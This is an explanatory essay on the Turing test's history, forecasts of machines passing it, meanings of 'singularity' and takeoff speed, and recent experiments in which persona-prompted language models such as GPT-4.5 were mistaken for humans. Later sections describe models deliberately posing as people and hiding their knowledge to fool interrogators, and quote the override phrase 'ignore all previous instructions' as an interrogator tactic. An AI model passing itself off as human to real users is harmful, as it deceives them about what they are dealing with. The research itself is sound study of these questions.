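# When machines pass the Turing test, and whether a sudden singularity will follow

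## What is the Turing test, and what would count as a singularity?

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a human judge, conversing by text, tries to tell a machine from a person. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 under the name "imitation game". The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history that would be caused by runaway technological change, most likely through machines that improve themselves. The two ideas have separate histories, though popular accounts combine them into one story in which a machine learns to talk like a person, machines then overtake people, and soon nobody can keep up. A forecast of one can be used as a forecast of the other only with an explanation of the steps between them.

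### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a party game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and then says which is the man and which is the woman. They type their answers, ideally on a teleprinter, so that their voices don't reveal who they are. The man tries to make the interrogator take him for the woman. If asked about his hair, he might reply that the longest strands are nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth. She can add that she is the real woman, but the man can type the same.

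A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often in this game as in the game between a man and a woman. He replaced "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with this question. He hoped to draw a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. Typed questions avoid penalising a machine for its looks and can cover almost any field of human endeavour. His examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess problem and a sum. The witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives 105621, which is a hundred too low. Later in the article, Turing explains that a machine in the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would expose it.

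It is less clear whom the machine has to imitate. When Turing first describes the game, the machine's rival is a woman, and some commentators have concluded that the machine must impersonate one. A few pages later, though, Turing makes the rival a man. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings in the article: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of the article, argues that the machine need not pose as a woman and that the man-and-woman game is a control experiment used to score the machine. On this reading, if men fool the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine that also fools the interrogator 30 times has done as well as Turing asked, even though an interrogator who tossed a coin would be wrong about 50 times. Most modern experimenters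 leave out the man-and-woman game and compare the machine's success rate with the 50% expected by chance, which in this example is a much harder standard.

In 1948, Turing sketched a forerunner of his conversational test that used chess, as *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) recounts. A weak player faces either another weak player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that an operator works through by hand, and has to tell which. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces Turing's later use of conversation to two of his critics, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. They were unimpressed by chess because it follows rules, and they wanted to see a machine master human language.

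Turing changed the game again in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion with Jefferson and the mathematician Max Newman. A jury replaces the lone interrogator and judges one hidden player instead of two, making this a two-party test rather than the three-party test of 1950. The jury judges many times, sometimes with a real man as the hidden player, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors.

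In a three-party test, the interrogator knows that exactly one player is a machine and can compare two answers to the same question. A juror in a two-party test has only one set of answers, and a trusting juror who calls everybody human will pass every machine. The machine's result should therefore be compared with how often jurors recognise real people as people. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, regard the three-party version as more demanding and point out that it is the only version for which Turing gave an explicit benchmark.

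### What Turing left open

The five-minute limit and 30 per cent threshold often associated with the Turing test come from a prediction, not from its rules. Turing guessed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. The organisers of a 2014 contest read this as a pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues call that a misinterpretation and note that Turing set no time limit, since the game ends when the interrogator decides. Gonçalves observes that Turing also didn't say how many interrogators a sound result would need. Turing never put a figure on the "considerable proportion" he mentioned in 1952, either.

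Turing was more definite about the judges, who should be average people with no expertise in machines and could ask anything. Gonçalves suggests he excluded experts because he had noticed that people stop seeing intelligence in a thing once they can explain and predict its behaviour, and he expected experts to do this with the machine. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who went through the radio scripts for IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, adds that Turing allowed the computer "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human, which would include pretending to be a foreigner who speaks the language poorly.

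Turing's interpreters disagree about whether a machine engineered specifically to pass the test can qualify. Gonçalves holds that it cannot, and cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing described one way of rigging a machine's education as gross cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside it. That seems too strict, because the 1950 article itself describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that slips in errors to confuse the interrogator. Turing's complaint in 1951 was about builders who plant the finished intelligence in the machine and call the result learning, not about machines that bluff during the conversation. The disagreement still matters in practice because experimenters now often give a language model a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular kind of person. Whether that counts as fair bluffing or as rigging depends on which of Turing's two texts one follows.

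Researchers also disagree about whether anyone should run the test. Gonçalves reads the imitation game as a thought experiment, with the shifting pairings as part of the method, and concludes that there has never been a practical Turing test. Temtsin and colleagues treat the article as a protocol that experimenters should follow exactly. Turing gave some support to both views. He mainly wanted to show what computers could do in principle, but he also wrote that the only satisfactory support for his belief would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment. Since he left the experiment half-specified, a claim that a machine "has passed the Turing test" is uninformative without the format, the length, the judges and the pass mark.

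### Machines beyond the test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. "About" and "most" are imprecise, so every forecast of AGI needs to state its own definition. Temtsin and colleagues mention a dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over what the term means in a contract worth 13 billion dollars. Superintelligence is a machine far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Some writers include a machine that thinks no better than a person but much faster. At a million times human speed, a year of thought would take about half a minute.

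Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round takes less time than the last, for example twelve months, then six, then three. Recursive self-improvement can also happen without an explosion. If the rounds take twelve months, then fifteen, then twenty, the systems are still improving themselves, but progress is slowing down.

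### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, for instance by going to infinity. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, seems to have been the first to apply the word to technology. In a memorial article, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about accelerating progress, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's sentence is about technology in general and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

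Other writers introduced the link to machines. The statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later applied von Neumann's word, "singularity", to that idea. In a 1983 magazine piece, Vinge compared the arrival of minds greater than ours to the centre of a black hole. His 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", popularized the term.

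By then it meant several things at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007):

- **Accelerating change**, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Technology feeds on itself, so change keeps speeding up, and people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will be wrong. In its strong form the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which make prediction possible.
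- **The event horizon**, Vinge's school. Once minds cleverer than human ones exist, people can no longer foresee what happens, much as a novelist cannot write convincing dialogue for a character far brighter than the novelist.
- **The intelligence explosion**, Good's school. Machines that are good enough at designing machines set off a chain of faster and faster improvements.

These claims are distinct, and their strong forms conflict. If smooth curves let a forecaster describe the world after superintelligence, there is no horizon beyond which prediction fails. If an explosion begins when machines take over their own design, the earlier curve is a poor guide to what follows. A person can also accept one claim and reject the rest. Steady acceleration for another century requires no machine that redesigns itself, and an intelligence explosion might end in a world that people had foreseen quite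 well.

The confusion persists. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", while describing one long exponential without any decisive tipping point. That is a singularity in Kurzweil's sense. Someone looking for an explosion in Good's sense could accept that description and still deny that one has begun.

### How fast is sudden?

Three growth curves recur throughout the dispute. In each formula, *x* is the growing quantity, *t* is time, and the other letters are constants.

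- **Exponential:** *x* = *x*₀e^(*kt*). The quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so that each doubling takes as long as the last and the value is finite at every date.
- **Hyperbolic:** *x* = *x*₀ / (1 − *t*/*T*). The percentage itself rises in proportion to the quantity, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last and the value passes every limit as *t* approaches the date *T*.
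- **Logistic:** *x* = *K* / (1 + *a*e^(−*kt*)). Growth looks exponential at first, slows down as the quantity nears a ceiling *K*, and then flattens out.

Only the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date, so it is the only one with a singularity in the mathematical sense. If an exponential and a hyperbolic quantity both start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years, they are at 1.41 and 1.33 after five years, and hardly any real data could distinguish them. After nineteen years the exponential quantity is at 3.7 and the hyperbolic one is at 20. After twenty, the exponential quantity is at 4 and the hyperbolic formula has no finite value. The start of a logistic curve is just as hard to distinguish from an exponential. A good fit to past figures is therefore weak evidence about which curve a quantity is following.

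Nothing physical becomes infinite, so energy, materials or some other limit must make the hyperbolic formula fail by the date *T*. For an intelligence explosion, progress would only have to accelerate for long enough to far exceed human ability before reaching such a limit. An exponential curve has no special date, so anyone who names a year for an accelerating-change singularity needs another criterion, such as a given amount of computing power.

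There is no agreed limit on how many years a "sudden" singularity could take. Writers in the field call the transition from roughly human-level machines to superintelligence the "takeoff". A hard takeoff would take minutes to months, and a soft one years or decades. Yudkowsky argued for a hard takeoff in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who also expected very fast change eventually but thought it would come gradually and be spread widely. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. A three-year takeoff would fit within one term of most parliaments, while a thirty-year one would give schools, courts and labour markets a generation to adjust. For a dispute about this century, a few years is a reasonable upper bound on "sudden".

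How suddenly an intelligence explosion could happen depends largely on what the machines have to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, because it takes less time to train a new model than to build the new factories that chip production may require. An explosion that software alone could sustain might therefore be sudden in the strict sense, but one that needed all three loops would have to wait for people or robots to build those factories.

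### From a passed test to runaway progress

The popular story that leads from Turing's game to the singularity consists of four claims:

1. A machine passes the Turing test.
2. A machine reaches general intelligence.
3. Machines take over the research that produces better machines.
4. Each round of that research comes faster than the last, and progress runs away.

Each of these claims can be false even if the ones before it are true. A machine may manage five minutes of small talk but be unable to do a month's work, so passing the test is weak evidence of general intelligence. A machine with general intelligence may still be a poor researcher if it lacks the judgement to pick the experiments worth running, or it may cost more to run than the scientists it would replace. Even if machines do all the research, discoveries may get harder to make faster than the machines get better at making them,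 in which case progress would continue without a runaway acceleration.

Later claims in the chain could also come true without the earlier ones. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Such a machine would fail his test, which is why Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's article, says that success in the game may be sufficient for thinking but cannot be necessary. Similarly, a system that was superb at programming and running experiments, but hopeless at passing for a person or at most other human tasks, could in principle automate AI research without the first two claims coming true.

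If someone accepts that machines have passed the test and gives each of the three later claims a 70 per cent chance, provided that the one before it holds, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. That is well below the confidence placed in any single claim. The chance of runaway progress is higher than this, because narrow research machines could arrive before general ones and start it without the whole chain holding. How much higher depends on how likely one thinks that is.

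## When did earlier forecasters expect a machine to pass?

Turing made the first forecast of when a machine would pass the test, in the article that introduced it. Others have made forecasts since, and enough time has gone by to check some of them.

### Turing's two dates

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (about 125 megabytes) to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He also predicted, in a forecast people quote less often, that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

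He presented both as his own beliefs and called them conjectures. The pass mark depends on how well men do in the man-and-woman game, not on the 70 per cent figure. If men fooled the interrogator in 40 games out of 100, a machine that did so in 30 would fulfil the forecast but would still fail the test.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, but he did estimate the size of the job. Guesses at the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end, supposed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction of it, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹. The Manchester computer had about 165,000, but he thought 10⁷ was practicable even with the techniques of the day, and he considered the machines fast enough already. The remaining problem was programming. Turing produced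 about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people might finish in fifty years if they threw nothing away (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10⁹). He wanted a quicker method and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it.

Turing gave a much later date in a BBC discussion in January 1952. Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years", which means 2052 or later. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, follows Copeland in calling it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000.

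Turing may have changed his mind, but he would have had to double his estimate within eight months. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that the article's bad reception was making him "excessively cautious", yet Turing still named the end of the century in a BBC lecture of May 1951, which a contributor to The Aperiodical (2018) has re-recorded from the original script.

He was more likely talking about two different feats. Fooling three interrogators in ten after five minutes is a partial success in a short game, whereas the full test has no time limit and a higher standard. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the 1950 game didn't bar any questions either, and a machine that wins three games in ten surely stands some chance. The two dates agree only if Newman meant a chance of surviving a long and hostile interrogation. The wording was probably not a slip of the tongue,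 since the speakers were reading from scripts they had revised, Turing most of all.

### The Loebner Prize

From 1991 to 2019, programmers could try to prove the earlier date right in an annual contest sponsored by the New York businessman Hugh Loebner. Each year, the program that seemed most human won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. Nobody ever won the two larger prizes, which Temtsin and colleagues describe. A program could win a silver medal and 25,000 dollars by fooling half the judges in a three-party test, or a gold medal and 100,000 dollars by passing a "Total Turing Test" that also required a robot body.

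The rules changed often. Early entrants could restrict the conversation to a single topic, such as "whimsical conversation", until the organisers lifted that restriction in 1995. Conversations lasted from five to 25 minutes. In the contest of January 2000, as Turing's fifty years were running out, judges mistook a person for a computer ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. In the 2008 final, each judge had five minutes to talk to a program and a person side by side, and a program called Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges. The judges were therefore right about Elbot 75 per cent of the time, whereas Turing had forecast that they would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time by 2000.

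Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called the contest a publicity stunt that did nothing for the field, and offered a prize to anyone who could stop it. Successful entrants won the bronze medal with evasion and stock phrases, much like ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned its users' sentences back into questions. The contest is therefore good evidence of what hobbyists could do with simple tricks, but weaker evidence about the field, because a well-funded laboratory had little reason to compete for 25,000 dollars. It also ended too early to measure later progress in chatbots. The last contest in the traditional format took place in 2018, two years before OpenAI released GPT-3. In 2019 the organisers dropped the human players and let the public chat with programs that they knew to be programs.

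### What specialists expected in 2009

Most surveys of AI researchers ask about human-level intelligence. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) also asked about the Turing test as a separate milestone. They surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington in March 2009. Eleven came from universities, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked in companies or independent research groups. Seventeen were actively doing AI research.

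The researchers asked when AI would reach each of four milestones:

- passing the Turing test;
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, who would be eight or nine years old;
- doing science of Nobel quality;
- going beyond the human level.

Respondents gave a best guess for each milestone and the dates by which they were 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent confident. For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent, according to the *AGI-09 Survey* summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts. In the blog post *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Elhefnawy (2010) reads the published chart as showing that fifteen of the 21 respondents expected a machine to pass by the 2040s. Some answered "never", particularly about the superhuman milestone.

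These dates are hard to interpret for two reasons. People who attend a conference on general intelligence probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do, as AI Impacts points out. At a 2006 conference of AI academics, most of whom did not work on general intelligence, 41 per cent said computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years. The 2009 respondents also didn't share a definition of the test. The researchers told those who asked to assume an hour's conversation instead of five minutes, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass the shorter version. The others could have had either in mind.

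Every respondent put the superhuman milestone last or level with another, but they disagreed about the order of the other three. The researchers give some of the reasons in their magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010). One respondent expected Nobel-quality science to be easier than the Turing test, because a machine clever enough to pass would have to hide its mental superiority. Another thought both needed the same kinds of intelligence, but that a machine taking the test would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third suggested that the third-grade milestone might come first, since better language processing might get a machine through a school exam without making it as intelligent as a third-grader.

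### How good is the record of such forecasts?

The best-known study of these forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave some date for a machine with roughly human mental performance, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single median year. These years varied widely, but experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the joke that forecasters always expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths.

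The most quoted result of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions could not be distinguished from non-experts', rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public data did not separate experts from non-experts, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column behind the result mixed experts who had given no reasons with non-experts who had listened to experts. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about how he had coded the data. He added that Grace could find the error only because they had published the data.

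AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* sorts an edited version of the data into AI researchers, researchers in general intelligence, futurists and others. The groups looked fairly different. Researchers in general intelligence were more optimistic than other AI researchers, which supports the suspicion about the AGI-09 sample. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was almost exactly zero (−0.017). This counts against the joke about deaths, which implies that older forecasters would predict shorter waits.

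The correction leaves another weakness in the data. People who make public statements predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, presumably because those who think human-level AI is a century away seldom write articles about it. The database contains only six predictions from before 1980, and these probably gave earlier dates than later predictions did. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted a whole 1970s survey of computer scientists as a single prediction, although most of its respondents expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014. The familiar story that the whole field promised thinking machines within a few years therefore partly reflects who chose to make public predictions.

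Few of the 95 predictions concern the Turing test, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone forecast a pass. Armstrong and Sotala include Turing among their examples and say he predicted that an AI would pass the test by 2000, but he did not write that. They also treat Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a pass by 2029 as checkable in its current form, although it too needs a test format and a pass mark.

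### Scoring the forecasts

The forecast dates can now be checked against results from language models. Temtsin and colleagues report in their review that in five-minute, three-party games in 2025, interrogators correctly identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in only 24 per cent of games in one group of participants and 31 per cent in another. In their own test, which had no time limit, an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, fooled one of 37 interrogators.

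| Forecast | Pass mark used for the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: about 2000 | Three-party, five minutes, interrogators right at most 70% of the time | Came true, about 25 years late |
| Turing, 1952: 2052 or later | The machine stands some chance, no questions barred | Already wrong: far too cautious |
| Turing, 1952: 2052 or later | No time limit, and the machine does as well as a man posing as a woman | Open; GPT-4-Turbo failed |
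| Baum and colleagues, 2009 survey: median 2040 | Three-party, five minutes, interrogators right no more than half the time | About 15 years too late |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 survey: median 2040 | One hour | Open; the language-model games that Temtsin and colleagues review last 15 minutes at most |

Turing's forecast could be scored more generously. The organisers of the 2014 contest claimed that their winning program, Eugene Goostman, had reached the figure Turing predicted, which would make his forecast only fourteen years late. But the program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and the judges may have excused answers from a child that they would have held against an adult.

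The survey's median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of a pass by 2020 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. A straight line between the two gives about 20 per cent by 2025, so a pass by then would not prove the forecast wrong. The forecast is also more fairly judged against the hour-long version of the test, which the researchers recommended to respondents who asked.

Turing's second forecast has done worse than his first. People now casually say that language models "think", but anyone who says so seriously can still expect to be contradicted. Temtsin and colleagues, for instance, object to studies that infer thinking from a passed test.

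### Wrong about the date, or about the route?

Turing expected a machine to pass in about fifty years, and it took about 75. But he was right that the way forward was to build a machine that learns. He also expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, much as engineers are with language models today.

Turing badly underestimated the storage needed, at least for the method that worked. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, which interrogators identified correctly in 44 per cent of fifteen-minute games when it had a persona prompt, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, some 6,500 times his estimate of 10⁹. This is not a minimum, because a smaller model might do as well. The figure falls within the range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ that Turing quoted for the whole brain. The storage he asked for was available on time, since by 2000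 an ordinary home computer could hold 10⁹ digits many times over, so a lack of it was not what kept machines from passing.

The specialists surveyed in 2009 made a different mistake, about what would advance the field. They moved their dates by only a few years when asked to assume an extra $100 billion a year for research, and several thought that so much money would slow the work down. Many expected progress to come from theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and a strong majority thought that designs combining many approaches would contribute more than any single technique. The programs that later fooled interrogators were very large neural networks trained mainly on text, which is close to a single technique, and companies spent enormous sums on them. The survey was mainly about human-level AI, however, and the same route may or may not lead there.

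They also overestimated how hard the disguise would be. The respondents who ranked the Turing test above Nobel-quality science were right that a machine would have to hide its strengths and imitate human weaknesses, but they feared that building in those weaknesses would take years. A short written instruction was enough; for a two-party test, experimenters told GPT-4 that it was young, didn't know very much and was bad at maths. The disguise did matter in the three-party games of 2025, where interrogators' accuracy against GPT-4.5 fell below 50 per cent in both groups only when the model had a persona prompt.

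The largest error about the route was to assume that only a general intelligence could pass. Baum and colleagues made this assumption when they asked what harm might follow if "the first AGI that can pass the Turing test" came from the military, a company or an open-source project. The respondent who thought that language processing alone might get a machine through a third-grade exam had seen that a narrower system could be enough, though for another milestone. So had the researchers who worried about chatbots and the five-minute version. Someone who in 2009 expected a pass in 2040 and superhuman machines soon afterwards cannot now bring both dates forward by fifteen years. They put the dates close together because they believed that the machine that passed would be a general intelligence, and the five-minute game turned out not to require one.

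## Have language models already passed the test?

The first claim of a pass to attract worldwide attention came in 2014, at a contest marking sixty years since Turing's death. The program Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed because this exceeded the 30% in Turing's forecast. Few specialists accepted the claim. Two-thirds of the judges had still recognised it as a program, and it posed as a foreign 13-year-old, which excused the ignorance, odd grammar and sudden changes of subject that usually expose a simple chatbot.

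Language models later did better, at first in two-party tests. In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played Human or Not?, an online game in which they chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They guessed right in only 60% of their games against bots. In a later five-minute test, interrogators took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games and its successor, GPT-4o, in 77%. Both models were given persona prompts. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, with its best prompt, seemed human in 49.7% of games, while real people seemed human in 66%.

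### The five-minute games

Most claims that a machine has passed the Turing test rest on three-party tests by Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. Their paper *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) describes three experiments. They released the results of the first two as a preprint in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published all three in May 2026.

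Jones and Bergen first recruited 126 psychology students from their own university, then repeated the experiment with 158 adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human to be identified. The interrogator had two chat windows side by side, sent the first message in each, and had five minutes in total. The interrogator then chose which player was the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, which typically contained eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

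The researchers gave the language models one of two prompts. The plain prompt told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied facts that human players would know, such as recent news, how the game worked and what the participants were earning. The persona prompt added instructions to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The software delayed each reply according to the length of the messages, so that the model's speed would not reveal that it was a machine.

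If interrogators pick the machine as the human half the time, they may be unable to tell it from a person, or they may not be trying. Jones and Bergen therefore included the 1960s program ELIZA. Attentive interrogators should recognize it as a machine, and they mostly did. The win rates, or the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human, were as follows.

| System | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
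|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 with plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o with plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the real human significantly more often than chance in both groups. LLaMA-3.1-405B did so only in the Prolific group. Among the students, it won slightly less than half its games, a shortfall small enough to be due to chance.

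Because GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time, an interrogator who knew its win rate could reverse every verdict and be right 73% of the time, so in a strict sense people and machine were distinguishable. Jones and Bergen reply that real people differ too. If two humans played against each other, one might regularly seem more human, and nobody would conclude that the winner was a machine. Interrogators compare each player with their own idea of how people and AI systems write, and a real person can fit that idea badly. Some of ELIZA's wins came about this way, including one in which the interrogator thought an AI would surely not be so rude. Jones and Bergen add that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had also told them to play a slangy 19-year-old.

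The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, quotes Bergen as saying that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

Jones and Bergen argue that a pass still counts if it depends on a prompt the experimenters wrote, because every program needs instructions and a company could train the same behaviour into a model without the prompt. They also point out that superficial tricks can make a player look plausible, but that in a three-party test the machine has to look more human than an actual person answering at the same time. That is a good reply to the charge of cheating, since the prompt contains a character and not the answers. However, 73% isn't a typical result, because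 Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and these models after they performed best in a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models. Someone who simply opened a chatbot and asked it to act human should expect a lower figure.

### What gave the machines away

Turing imagined interrogators who would ask for sonnets, sums and chess moves, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about things like the player's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

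Interrogators were most often right when they used either of two tactics that few of them tried. One was to type something bizarre, such as random letters or nonsense words. The other was a "jailbreak", a message intended to make a model drop its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". These tactics may work because they are unlike the conversations a model has learned from, or the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily produce more of it.

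When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often cited writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%), but different reasons went with correct verdicts. Interrogators did well when they noticed how directly a player handled questions, for instance that one kept answering with another question, or when they judged a player human for not knowing something an AI would know. A modern machine therefore has to hide its knowledge to pass, as some of the specialists surveyed in 2009 had expected.

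The students were better interrogators than the Prolific workers. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they were also more accurate with almost every other type of question. They may have benefited from sharing a campus with the human players, since they could ask about the latest slang or where to eat lunch. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of games. Jones and Bergen found no personal characteristic that predicted accuracy in both groups, and neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots helped consistently.

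### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is short for two conversations, so in the third experiment Jones and Bergen extended the games to fifteen minutes and did not let interrogators finish early. They recruited 205 people through Prolific, who played 396 games with about 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested GPT-5 instead, again with the persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMA 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's result was on the borderline of being significantly better than chance.

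GPT-4.5 won 76% of the five-minute Prolific games and GPT-5 won 59% of the fifteen-minute games, but the model changed as well as the length, so the difference can't be attributed to time alone. LLaMA allows a cleaner comparison, because Jones and Bergen used the same model and persona in both experiments and recruited the interrogators from the same website. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. With about 140 or 150 games on each side, a drop of that size could be chance, but interrogators in the five-minute experiments were also more accurate against LLaMA when games ran longer. Extra time probably helps interrogators a little, though tripling it did not bring their accuracy back above 50%.

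### The contrary result from New Zealand

Temtsin and colleagues, at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch and Oregon State University, got the opposite result. In the August 2026 version of their article, they argue that nobody before them had followed Turing's instructions closely. They set no time limit and ran Turing's man-and-woman game for comparison.

The tests took place in person. The interrogator sat in one room with two laptops, one for each hidden player, and gave the verdict by sticking a note that said "HUMAN" on one and "COMPUTER" on the other. Everybody first practised with a dummy chatbot. Temtsin and colleagues kept students and staff of computer science and philosophy out of the computer game, because Turing wanted interrogators who were not experts. After they excluded faulty trials, 37 games of each kind remained, played by 185 people who each played only once.

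Interrogators identified the computer, which was running OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games, so it fooled them 3% of the time. In the game with a man and a woman, they identified the players correctly 16 times, so the men fooled them in 21 of 37 games, or 57%. By Turing's own comparison, the machine should have fooled interrogators about as often as the men did. Temtsin and colleagues attach these figures to the wrong games in one sentence of their results, but their abstract and statistical tables show the correct assignment.

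Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that language models have passed the test are premature, and suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the computer and 24 minutes to tell the man from the woman. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. They recommend that experimenters who run both games in a planned time slot allow at least 44 minutes.

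### A test in Finnish

A third group of interrogators did no better than chance in a test run entirely in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026 and had preregistered a prediction that it would fail. Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In an earlier imitation game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

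Segersven and Henttonen used a slightly different format from a live chat. The interrogator sent each question to a person and to the model, then read both answers side by side. After at least three questions, the interrogator gave a final verdict. In 36 games, 17 final verdicts were right and 16 were wrong. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the interrogators had marked themselves as uncertain.

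They also had the model write the persona instead of writing it themselves. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It produced instructions to play a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes quickly on a phone, forgets details, sometimes dodges a question and avoids lists and balanced arguments. This weakens Bergen's remark that models can't easily work out what it takes to seem human, at least for this newer model, although someone still had to ask it for the prompt as a separate step.

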